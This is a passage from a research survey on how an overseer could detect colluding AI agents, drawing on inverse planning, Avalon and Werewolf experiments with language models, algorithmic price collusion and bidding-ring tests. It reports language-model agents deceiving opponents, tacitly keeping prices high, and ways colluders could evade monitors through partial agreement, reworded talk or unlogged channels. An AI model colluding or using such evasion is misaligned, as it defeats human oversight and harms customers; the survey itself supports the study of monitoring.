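### Cooks who infer each other's tasks

In *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), two or three agents prepare a dish together in a simulated kitchen without communicating. They all know the recipe and that they are on the same team, but not who is doing what, so they have to infer that themselves from one another's actions.

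The method, Bayesian Delegation, considers every way of assigning agents to the available sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, there are four possible assignments. The agents split the work in two of them and share a sub-task in the other two. Each agent gives a higher starting probability to assignments that would take less time, then updates these probabilities based on everyone's moves, using the same kind of formula as Shum and colleagues. At every step, it picks the most likely assignment and does its own part. If that assignment puts two agents on one sub-task, each plans for both and carries out its own part of the plan.

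An agent uses only the history that everyone can see, and ignores what it privately intended a moment ago. An outside observer could therefore run the same calculation.

Wu and colleagues tested teams on three recipes in three kitchens, with up to 100 time steps for each dish. They compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler methods:

| Method used by every agent | Average steps, two agents | Average steps, three agents |
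|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting probabilities, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Equal starting probabilities, then updated | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Agents never share a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each agent does whatever it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, sensible starting assumptions provided most of the benefit. Watching the partner saved only about two steps, compared with about seven when there were three agents. The two slowest methods failed in a kitchen completely divided by a counter, because they cannot represent two agents working on one sub-task by passing food across the counter.

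The results for mixed teams were less clear. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average of 48.3 steps when Bayesian Delegation worked with other methods. The method with equal starting probabilities averaged 48.8, a difference within the margin of error. But Bayesian Delegation did help weak partners. Two agents that each did whatever they could finish soonest took 71 steps, while one such agent paired with a Bayesian Delegation agent took 59.

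The researchers also recruited 60 people to judge what the cooks were doing in six scenes, and kept the 45 who passed a comprehension check. Of the five methods, Bayesian Delegation came closest to their judgements, although Wu and colleagues had tuned β on the same data. In one scene, a cook puts a chopped tomato on the counter. It may be passing the tomato on for plating or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce, and an observer needs to see a few more steps to tell which.

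### The number of possible teams

Three agents can divide into teams in five ways: all together, all separate, or any of three pairs with one agent left out. For larger groups the count follows from a simple rule. Pick one agent and choose which k of the other n agents are not on its team. Those k can then divide among themselves in B(k) ways, so

B(n + 1) = Σ C(n, k) × B(k), with k running from 0 to n,

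where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n, and B(0) = 1. The total soon becomes enormous. An overseer who assumes that there is at most one coalition, and that everyone else acts alone, has far fewer possibilities to consider:

| Agents | Ways to divide into teams | Ways with at most one coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 115,975 | 1,014 |
| 20 | About 52 trillion | 1,048,556 |

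The number of hypotheses grows further when the agents' goals are also unknown. If each team, or each agent working alone, could have any of five goals, three agents would give 205 hypotheses instead of 5. Planning also gets harder as teams grow. A hunter has five options at each step, including staying put, so a team of three has 125 possible joint moves and a team of ten has nearly 10 million.

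Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly. They suggest sampling hypotheses instead of checking them all, or ruling some out using visible signs of group membership. People use clothing and language this way, at the risk of bias. For AI agents, a log of who has contacted whom could serve the same purpose, but the observer would then rule out colluders who used an unlogged channel.

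Another approach takes less computation because it skips planning. In *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022) choose landmarks, such as waypoints in a building, and measure how closely each agent's actions match the usual routes to each one. A standard clustering algorithm then groups agents that seem to be heading for the same places. This may be enough to predict where a crowd is going, but agents with the same destination may not be cooperating. On the grants committee, an honest reviewer who prefers the second proposal could be grouped with the colluders.

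### When agents aren't rational or their goal isn't listed

Inverse planning for groups, like inverse planning for one agent, assumes that agents are roughly rational and that their goals are among those the observer considers. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) use the routes simulated pedestrians take to infer what they want and believe. They note that strongly irrational or deliberately misleading routes would break the link between intention and behaviour.

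The constant β allows for random mistakes but not for consistent habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) accounts for habits by learning how an agent behaves when it pursues each candidate goal. When agents had a systematic bias, this raised the F1 score by more than 0.5. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. But the method needs recordings of agents pursuing each goal, so using it to detect a secret coalition would first require recordings of agents colluding.

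Language-model agents do seem to have such habits. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, find its way across grids. Some grids contained a key but no door to unlock. The model nearly always reached its goal, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. An observer using inverse planning could easily mistake this for a plan that needs a key. The model also made more mistakes on larger and more maze-like grids, which an observer could misread as a lack of interest in the goal. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet the strong assumptions needed to identify a goal from behaviour alone.

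*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same model. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers how much an agent values each situation from its choices. The inferred values correctly predicted 45.2% of moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The method did considerably better on moves by an optimal planner, so the model's inconsistency probably caused some of the errors. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Stronger models may well be more consistent, but an overseer would have to check this before relying on their actions as evidence.

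A goal missing from the list causes a different error. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to one, even if none of them fits well. Shum and colleagues say that their representation doesn't easily capture punishment or dislike. If one hunter were following another only to spoil its hunt, the program could only classify them as a team or as separate, and it could assign a high probability to either.

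### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

A language model can suggest goals that a programmer didn't think of. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to list possible explanations and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. They then apply Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic rather than the language model.

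In their main test, someone walks toward a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one, passing up a Mexican one. The best of 20 explanations is that this person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers asked the same model, GPT-4o, for the probabilities directly, it gave 1.2%, and reasoning step by step raised this only to 11.9%. Newer models can still make mistakes of this kind. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well frontier models choose among listed goals, and reports problems including invented evidence and overconfidence after only a few observations.

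With two people, the observer also has to infer what each believes about the other. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar hybrid to household scenes in which one person may be helping another, hindering them or acting independently. If Alice moves Bob's book, she may be hiding it, or she may wrongly believe that he wants it elsewhere. Several combinations of goal and belief often fit equally well, so each test question gives two of three facts (what a person believes about the scene, what they want, and what they think the other wants) and asks about the third. The hybrid beat the multimodal models it was tested against, but an overseer would have to infer all three.

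Talk can resolve some of this ambiguity. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, inferred a team's shared goal from its moves and spoken instructions, using GPT-3 to estimate how likely each instruction would be under each goal. Their program identified the goal faster and with less uncertainty than it did from moves alone. It assumed that the teammates were communicating sincerely.

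Another hybrid method does not assume that agents are rational. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might produce an agent's behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule to favour those that are short and predict its actions. If a household robot puts a toy on a chair, for example, a program for bringing toys to chairs gains probability. A program could also describe a pointless habit, such as collecting useless keys. Jha and colleagues tested the method partly on language-model agents doing chores in a simulated home, and across all their tests it was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives. However, it predicts what one agent will do next, so finding a coalition would still require comparing programs for whole groups, across all the possible teams.

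## Finding the hidden team in social deduction games

Unlike the stag hunters and cooks, a few players in social deduction games such as Avalon, Werewolf (also known as Mafia) and Among Us have a reason to hide their team. They know who their partners are, and everyone else tries to expose them. An observer therefore has to deal with lies and staged behaviour. The true roles are on record, so researchers can measure exactly how often the other players identify the hidden team. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) stresses this advantage.

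### Counting the possible spies

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) uses the five-player version of Avalon, in which three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. Players take turns proposing two or three people for a mission, and all five vote publicly on each proposal. If a majority approves, each person on the mission secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance members have to choose success, but spies can choose either, and a single choice of failure makes the mission fail. Everyone then learns how many people chose failure, but not who. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones.

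Call the players A to E. There are 10 possible pairs of spies, and each player is in four of them, so an outside observer starts by giving everyone a 40% chance of being a spy. Then A and B go on a mission together and it fails. At least one of them must be a spy, which rules out the three pairs made up of C, D and E only. Of the seven pairs left, four include A, four include B, and two include each of the others. If the seven are equally likely, A and B each have a 4/7 chance of being a spy and the others 2/7. (This is a simplification. Two spies on one mission might both choose failure, so a single failure vote would count slightly against A and B being partners.)

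If A is loyal, A now knows that B is a spy, but has no way to prove it, because a spy in A's position would also blame B. Suppose that A does accuse B. Let a loyal A do this 90% of the time, and a spy whose partner is someone else also 90% of the time, but let two spies turn on each other only 30% of the time. Next, D votes for a mission consisting of A and C. Let D do this 80% of the time if D is a spy with a partner on that mission, and 40% of the time otherwise. Multiplying each pair's probability by these invented rates gives the following chances of being a spy, which add up to 200% in each row because there are two spies:

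| What the observer has seen | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The mission of A and B fails | 57% | 57% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| A accuses B | 53% | 53% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| D votes for a mission of A and C | 59% | 45% | 27% | 41% | 27% |

The accusation leaves A and B equally suspect. It mainly lowers the chance that they are partners, from 14% to 5%. D's vote makes both A and D more suspect, although A has done nothing new, because the vote is most likely if A and D are the spies. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives an example from Werewolf, in which one player, the Seer, can learn other players' roles. A player's claim to be the Seer can raise both the probability that they are the Seer and the probability that they are a werewolf bluffing.

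Some language models fail at the elimination step. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle with five players, two of them evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, and then Carol and Dave do the same. Each failed mission must have included an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve is innocent. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this, and a sample answer gives every player a 50% chance of being evil. Larger models solved the puzzle but had trouble in longer games.

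### Deduction without conversation

Serrino and colleagues' program DeepRole made this kind of calculation while playing. In their version of Avalon, one Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the spies are. If the Resistance wins, a spy called the Assassin gets to guess who Merlin is, and a correct guess gives the spies the victory. For each pair of spies there are three possible Merlins and two possible Assassins, so DeepRole considers 60 assignments of roles. It updates them with

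P(roles given play) ∝ P(roles) × (1 if possible, 0 if not) × Π P(each player's moves given its role and what it would know)

where Π means multiplying over all five players. The middle factor is necessary because DeepRole estimates each player's moves separately. Suppose it considers an assignment in which both people on a failed mission are loyal. It assumes that each of them chose success, as loyal players must, and finds nothing unlikely about either choice. Only by looking at the two together can it tell that the mission would have succeeded.

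DeepRole estimates the probability of a move by working out a strategy for every player. It repeatedly simulates the rest of the game and shifts each player's strategy toward moves that would have done better, a technique called counterfactual regret minimization. Avalon is too large to simulate to the end, so neural networks estimate the value of later positions. DeepRole learned entirely by playing against itself.

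On a popular Avalon website, DeepRole won 60% of its 80 games when it joined four humans, compared with 48% for a fifth human. The human players could chat, but DeepRole sent no messages and ignored theirs. It did better than humans both as a spy and as a member of the Resistance, though it played only 37 games for the Resistance. Serrino and colleagues also had it follow all-human games from a Resistance player's seat, which is closer to an overseer's position. The probability it gave to the true pair of spies rose during the game, and rose faster in games that the Resistance won. When DeepRole itself played for the Resistance and three missions failed, it had often settled on the wrong people as spies.

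Rahimirad and colleagues added conversation in a program called GRAIL, which plays a six-player version of Avalon with two evil players and no Merlin. A probability model, trained on the moves from more than 100,000 games, estimates who might be evil. A language model reads the chat and judges only whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. Most of GRAIL's success against AI opponents came from the probability model, which won 75% of games without using the chat to judge anyone, even when a small model wrote its messages. Reading the chat mattered more against humans, who were also better at deceiving GRAIL than language models were.

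In the test with humans, three AI agents and one person played against two people in evil roles. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games, and teams with OpenAI's o4-mini won 4 of 15, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among language models playing without GRAIL's probability model, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did worse than one with 70 billion because it was too compliant and tended to let evil players join missions when they asked.

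### Whether deception improves faster than detection

Early experiments suggested that language models' ability to deceive was improving faster than their ability to detect deception. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a game in which one of several people locked in a house is a killer. More advanced models were better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Their advantage seemed to come from stronger arguments in the discussions after each murder, since the models' other actions were much the same.

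Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Among Us*, with 18 models and 2,054 games. Five crewmates carry out tasks while two impostors pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when they can. After someone reports a body, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. *Lies We Can See* (2026) points out that, unlike other social deduction games, this one has a phase of physical action as well as meetings, so players can deceive through both.

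Each model received two Elo ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above its opponents should win about 76% of the time. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, had much higher impostor ratings than other models, but as crewmates they were only about as good as smaller models without this training.

These ratings measure wins, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying an impostor. Each game also has five crewmates and two impostors, so a single model's skill affects the result less when it plays as a crewmate. Crewmate ratings could therefore stay close together even if models were improving equally at both roles.

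In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) directly measured how often loyal agents identified traitors. Each game had ten agents, including three traitors, all running on the same model. The loyal agents voted for a traitor 56% of the time with DeepSeek-V3 and 55% with GPT-4o-mini, but only 10% with GPT-4o. In the first vote, three of a loyal agent's eight possible targets are traitors, so random voting would be right 38% of the time. GPT-4o's loyal agents did far worse, which suggests that the traitors were steering them. With all three models, the traitors always voted as a bloc, a pattern that might have been visible from a simple count of the public votes. Curvo suggests that deception may improve faster than detection, but ran only ten games per model. Because both sides used the same model, the results also don't show how much the outcomes depended on the traitors' skill at lying or the loyal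 agents' gullibility.

To separate them, Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, put different models in different roles. Their game, Mini-Mafia, begins with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The mafioso kills one villager, the detective learns who did it, and the surviving villager has to decide which of the other two to believe. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

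log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m is greater than d by 0.5, the mafioso wins 62% of the time when v is 1 and 73% when v is 2. So although Costa and Vicente call v detection, a villager with a high v will do worse whenever the liar is the more persuasive of the two.

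They fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten models and found no consistent advantage for larger models. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time.

The largest of these comparisons is *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which ran 31,472 games of Werewolf with models available in February 2026. Each game had eight players, two of them werewolves. The two best models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, did well both as werewolves and in every village role, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. If deception generally improved faster than detection, the best models should have stood out mainly as werewolves.

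The balance between the sides also depends heavily on the rules. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles, the villagers won 73.4% of games under standard rules and 56.7% under revised ones. Under the standard rules, the Seer could announce itself at once and the Doctor could protect it every night. The revised rules stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, among other changes. A win rate in one game is therefore weak evidence of whether models in general are better at lying or at catching liars.

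Win rates can also understate how well a model detects werewolves, because a player who has identified one still has to convince the others. The Seer learns one player's role for certain each night, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) tests detection and persuasion separately, as social reading and social influence, and a monitor mostly needs social reading.

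Counting lies is no more reliable. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites a Werewolf test called WOLF in which werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and other players judged who was being deceptive with about 52% accuracy. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), 95–100% of werewolves' statements were deceptive. Both deception rates depend on the speakers' own labels, and the gap between them suggests that the labels meant different things in the two tests.

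*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal activations of the two impostors in Among Us to make them more honest. The crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another, so the impostors had depended on deception. But *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that in 1,100 games of Among Us, impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. A monitor that checks statements for falsehoods would miss much of this equivocation.

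### Reasoning about minds or matching cues

A language model that spots a spy may have worked out what each player knows and wants, or it may have noticed wording that tends to go with lying. Wording does carry some information. In *The Mafiascum Dataset*, de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) trained a simple classifier, with no model of what any player knew, on the language of more than 700 online games of Mafia between humans. It reached an AUROC of 0.68 for players who had written at least 5,000 words, and 0.59 when the minimum was 50 words.

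Models also respond to cues that should be irrelevant. In Mini-Mafia, detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they happened to speak last, and players named Bob did 2.2 points better than players named Diana.

Outside games, researchers have used false-belief tests to argue about whether language models can track what others believe. In the classic test, Sally puts an object somewhere, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model passes if it predicts that Sally will look in the original place. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. Kosinski found that GPT-4 did well on 40 tasks newly written so that models could not have memorized the answers. When Ullman made small changes to such tasks, like making a container transparent, models made mistakes that people would not. But some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with tracking beliefs. A model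 that doesn't grasp that people can see into a transparent bag will get the answer wrong even if it reasons correctly about what someone who can't see inside would believe.

Studies disagree on whether newer reasoning models are better at theory-of-mind tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that they generally do no better than other models, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improves their results. It suggests that they often succeed by matching the answer options instead of working through the problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that reasoning makes models more robust on these tasks. Both could be right if reasoning helps models cope with altered questions without raising their average score.

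An overseer can use a model as a monitor without knowing whether it has a theory of mind, as long as its judgements hold up when the colluders behave differently from those in its tests. A monitor that relies on wording will fail once the colluders change their wording, but one that tracks who knew what, and who gained from each vote, is harder to fool. To check whether a monitor relies on wording, an overseer can change the names, phrasing and (where the meaning allows) speaking order in a transcript and see if the verdict changes. GRAIL suggests also letting an ordinary program do the elimination and using the language model only to interpret what people say. Option matching is a particular risk if the overseer asks which two of five agents are colluding, because the question implies that two of them are, and the model may simply pick the two that look most suspicious.

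### What the games leave out

Avalon players know that there is a hidden team, how many members it has, and that nobody will change sides, while an overseer of AI agents usually knows none of this.

Roles in these games also come with instructions. Curvo's prompts told the traitors to deceive, so the results don't show how often agents would form a secret team without being told to. Some newer experiments loosen the rules. *Four Bridges* (2026) lets an agent with private information decide whether to deceive the others, and *Even More Deception* (2026) includes a malevolent villager, so being a villager no longer guarantees good intentions. *Triadic Werewolf* adds a Jester, who traditionally wins by getting voted out. The Jester lies about as often as the werewolves but isn't on their team, so an observer who treats every liar as a member of the coalition will make mistakes.

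If the number of colluders is unknown, there are 27 hypotheses for five players instead of 10, assuming at most one coalition of any size. Not knowing whether a coalition exists matters much more. In Avalon, a failed mission proves that a spy was on it, because loyal players cannot choose failure, but honest AI agents often fail at tasks. Suppose 1 group in 100 contains a pair of spies, spies always sabotage their missions, and honest pairs fail by accident 5% of the time. After A and B fail, the chance that the group contains spies is about 13%, and the chance that A is a spy is 7%, compared with 57% in the game.

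Every ordinary game has a hidden team, so none of these experiments can measure how often a monitor would flag an innocent group. Researchers could measure this by including many games with no spies and not telling the monitor which ones they were.

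## Detecting collusion from moves and prices

Card players and sellers can collude without exchanging any message that an observer could read. The observer then has to judge whether matching moves, or prices that stay high together, are evidence of a plan. Two hunters who converge on a stag are probably cooperating, but two shops that charge the same price may just have the same costs.

### How much one player's moves reveal about another's

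Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for collusion by measuring the mutual information between players' actions. This is how much knowing one player's move helps an observer to guess the other's. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For players A and B,

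I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where the sum runs over every pair of moves a and b. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if the players chose independently.

For example, in a three-player game of rock-paper-scissors, players A and B may have secretly agreed on their moves before each round. Each plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. If they choose independently, each of the nine pairs of moves has a probability of 1/9, every fraction is 1, and the mutual information is 0. If B always plays the same move as A, three pairs have a probability of 1/3 each and the rest never occur. The fraction for those three pairs is (1/3) / (1/9) = 3, so the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The result is the same if B always plays the move that beats A's, because the measure detects any fixed relationship, even if the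 moves never match.

Colluders can hide by following their agreement only some of the time. If B copies A in half the rounds of rock-paper-scissors and plays at random in the others, their moves match in two thirds of rounds and the mutual information falls to 0.33 bits. Bonjour and colleagues report that their method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version was effective in poker. Poker is a harder test because honest players' actions also depend on one another. A large raise makes an honest opponent more likely to fold, so an observer needs to know how much mutual information to expect from honest players.

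A short record can also produce a misleadingly high score. Two independent players of rock-paper-scissors will show about 0.14 bits on average by chance over 20 rounds, but only about 0.003 over 1,000 rounds. The score is zero whenever nothing varies, even if two players have agreed to play rock in every round or two colluding sellers charge the same high price every day. To detect collusion between such sellers, an observer has to find out why neither cuts its price.

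### How pricing programs keep prices high

A seller can usually win customers by charging slightly less than its rival. If both sellers keep doing this, the price falls to what economists call the competitive price, where neither would gain from another cut. In tacit collusion, prices stay above that level because each seller would respond to the other's price cut in a way that made it unprofitable. Neither has to propose this arrangement or agree to it. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it is poorly suited to tacit collusion.

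Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would have charged about 1.92. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices covering slightly more than this range. They exchanged no messages and started with no knowledge of the market.

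The programs used Q-learning. Each one kept a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. An entry estimated the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After every period, the program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

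The learning rate α, usually 0.15, controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, usually 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The last term in the formula makes collusion possible. A price cut may raise this period's profit but lead the rival to charge less too, and the program gradually learns to give that cut a low estimate.

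The programs usually took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. By the end, they earned 70–90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over competing sellers, depending on the learning settings. With the usual settings, the figure was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether these profits came from poor learning rather than collusion. In earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and no interest in future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran their own programs under conditions that prevent collusion. When they reduced δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and programs without memory also made only modest gains. A gain of up to 12% could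 come from the spacing of the permitted prices. The programs could therefore learn to compete when competing was the only sensible strategy.

After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on as usual. When both programs had settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. The table shows what followed one cut from that price. The prices come from the experiment's averages, and the profits are calculated with the model's demand formula.

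| Period | Price of the seller forced to cut | Price of the other seller | Profit of the seller forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.25 |

The cut raised the cheating seller's profit by about 10% for one period, and the other seller's response then lowered it to about a fifth below its original level. Prices usually returned to their original level within five to seven periods. Each program remembered only the last period, but it had learned to respond to a pair of low prices with a slightly higher one, so both prices rose back together. Across all the price cuts tested, cheating typically reduced the cheater's long-run profit by 3–4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

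After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. A simple drift back to the usual price would not explain why prices first moved further away from it. Calvano and colleagues see this overshooting as part of a punishment.

### Language models as sellers

Real shops are unlikely to use Q-learning programs because they need so much practice, but language models need none. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 in almost the same market, with two sellers and 300 periods per run. Each seller saw up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans that it could read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a language model.

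Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers compared. One repeated an instruction to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The profit-focused prompt led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits, although its wording would probably not alarm a shop owner or a regulator. Asking the model would not have revealed the risk either, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a user into collusion.

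Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the sellers' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, they returned to early points in the runs, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the seller set its next price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

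These replacements show that the written plans influence prices, but not that a rival would have punished a price cut. To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues measured how each seller's price followed its rival's previous price. With the profit-focused prompt, a rival's price that was 0.10 lower predicted a price about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the other prompt, the predicted fall was only 0.002. These responses are far weaker than those of Calvano and colleagues' programs, so the sellers seem to have mostly avoided price wars. But the measure averages over ordinary price changes, and the reaction to a large, sudden cut could be stronger.

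Some of the high prices may have been mistakes. Sellers given the profit-focused prompt sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, which a competent cartel would have no reason to do. When one of these sellers faced a seller given the other prompt, it charged more and earned less.

When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt, prices were still high. They averaged 1.79 near the end of the runs, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues also note that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing, so how these models set prices is becoming a practical question.

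Sellers can also collude by behaving differently from one another. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms sold several products, remembered past rounds and did not communicate directly. They divided the market by each specialising in particular products. An observer looking for matching prices could miss this, because each firm would be charging a high price for something different. Collusion can also involve parties that don't compete with each other. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on shopping platforms and sellers that independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

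### Testing for bidding rings

Economists faced the problem of inferring collusion from prices long before AI agents set any. In a bidding ring, firms that should be competing for a contract decide among themselves who will win. The others may submit deliberately high "phantom" bids to make the auction look competitive. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived two tests from a model of honest bidding:

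- Conditional independence: once the observer accounts for everything publicly known about the firms' costs, one firm's bid should not help to predict another's.
- Exchangeability: a firm's bid should depend on its rivals' costs but not on who the rivals are. If two firms swapped costs, their patterns of bidding should swap too.

Phantom bids tend to fail the conditional independence test because the firms coordinate them. Ring members fail the exchangeability test if they bid less aggressively against each other than against outsiders with the same costs.

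Bajari and Ye applied these tests to contracts for resurfacing roads with oil and gravel in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They predicted each bid from the engineer's cost estimate, the firm's distance from the site, its spare capacity, its experience in the state and some facts about its rivals. The difference between the actual bid and the prediction is the part that public information can't explain. They then calculated the correlation r of these differences for each pair of firms that had met in n auctions, and converted it to a score:

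z = ½ ln [(1 + r) / (1 − r)] × √(n − 3)

For honest bidders, z should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Firms 2 and 4 bid against each other 67 times with a correlation of −0.525, which gives z = −0.583 × 8 = −4.66. When one of them bid surprisingly high, the other tended to bid surprisingly low, as an observer would expect if they were taking turns to win.

Four of the 23 pairs failed this test, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. Only the pair of firms 2 and 5 failed the pairwise test of exchangeability. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the failing pairs that rarely bid against each other, leaving firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5. The owner of firm 2 had been sentenced to prison for rigging bids in the 1980s, and the owner of firm 5 had paid a fine.

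Further analysis favoured competition despite this evidence. Bajari and Ye calculated the profit margin each firm must have added to its costs if all the firms were competing, and if either suspect pair was colluding. The margins implied by collusion were far higher than two industry experts considered plausible, so the probability of competition came out close to 1. The experts owned and ran firms in the same industry, though, which makes them an awkward source for this judgement.

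The tests can also flag honest firms. An early version of the analysis left out the firms' experience in each state, and many pairs of firms failed. When the researchers described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately suggested that the analysis was missing familiarity with state regulations. A careful ring of colluding firms can pass the tests. If every firm works out its honest bid and submits 1.1 times that amount, the bids are still independent and exchangeable, but the customer pays 10% more.

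### Agreement without a plan

AI agents have more reasons than road builders to behave alike without colluding. They may use the same news, data and forecasts, and they may be copies of one model with nearly identical instructions. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store offers ready-made pricing assistants, so two rival shops could easily choose the same one. If that assistant tends to set prices too high, both shops will overcharge without either reacting to the other. The high prices would then be evidence about the model, not about any relationship between the shops.

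Agents can reach complete agreement by copying one another, even when they gain nothing from agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of language-model agents a choice between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random option. The program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others currently favoured, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

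For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing option A closely followed the formula

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

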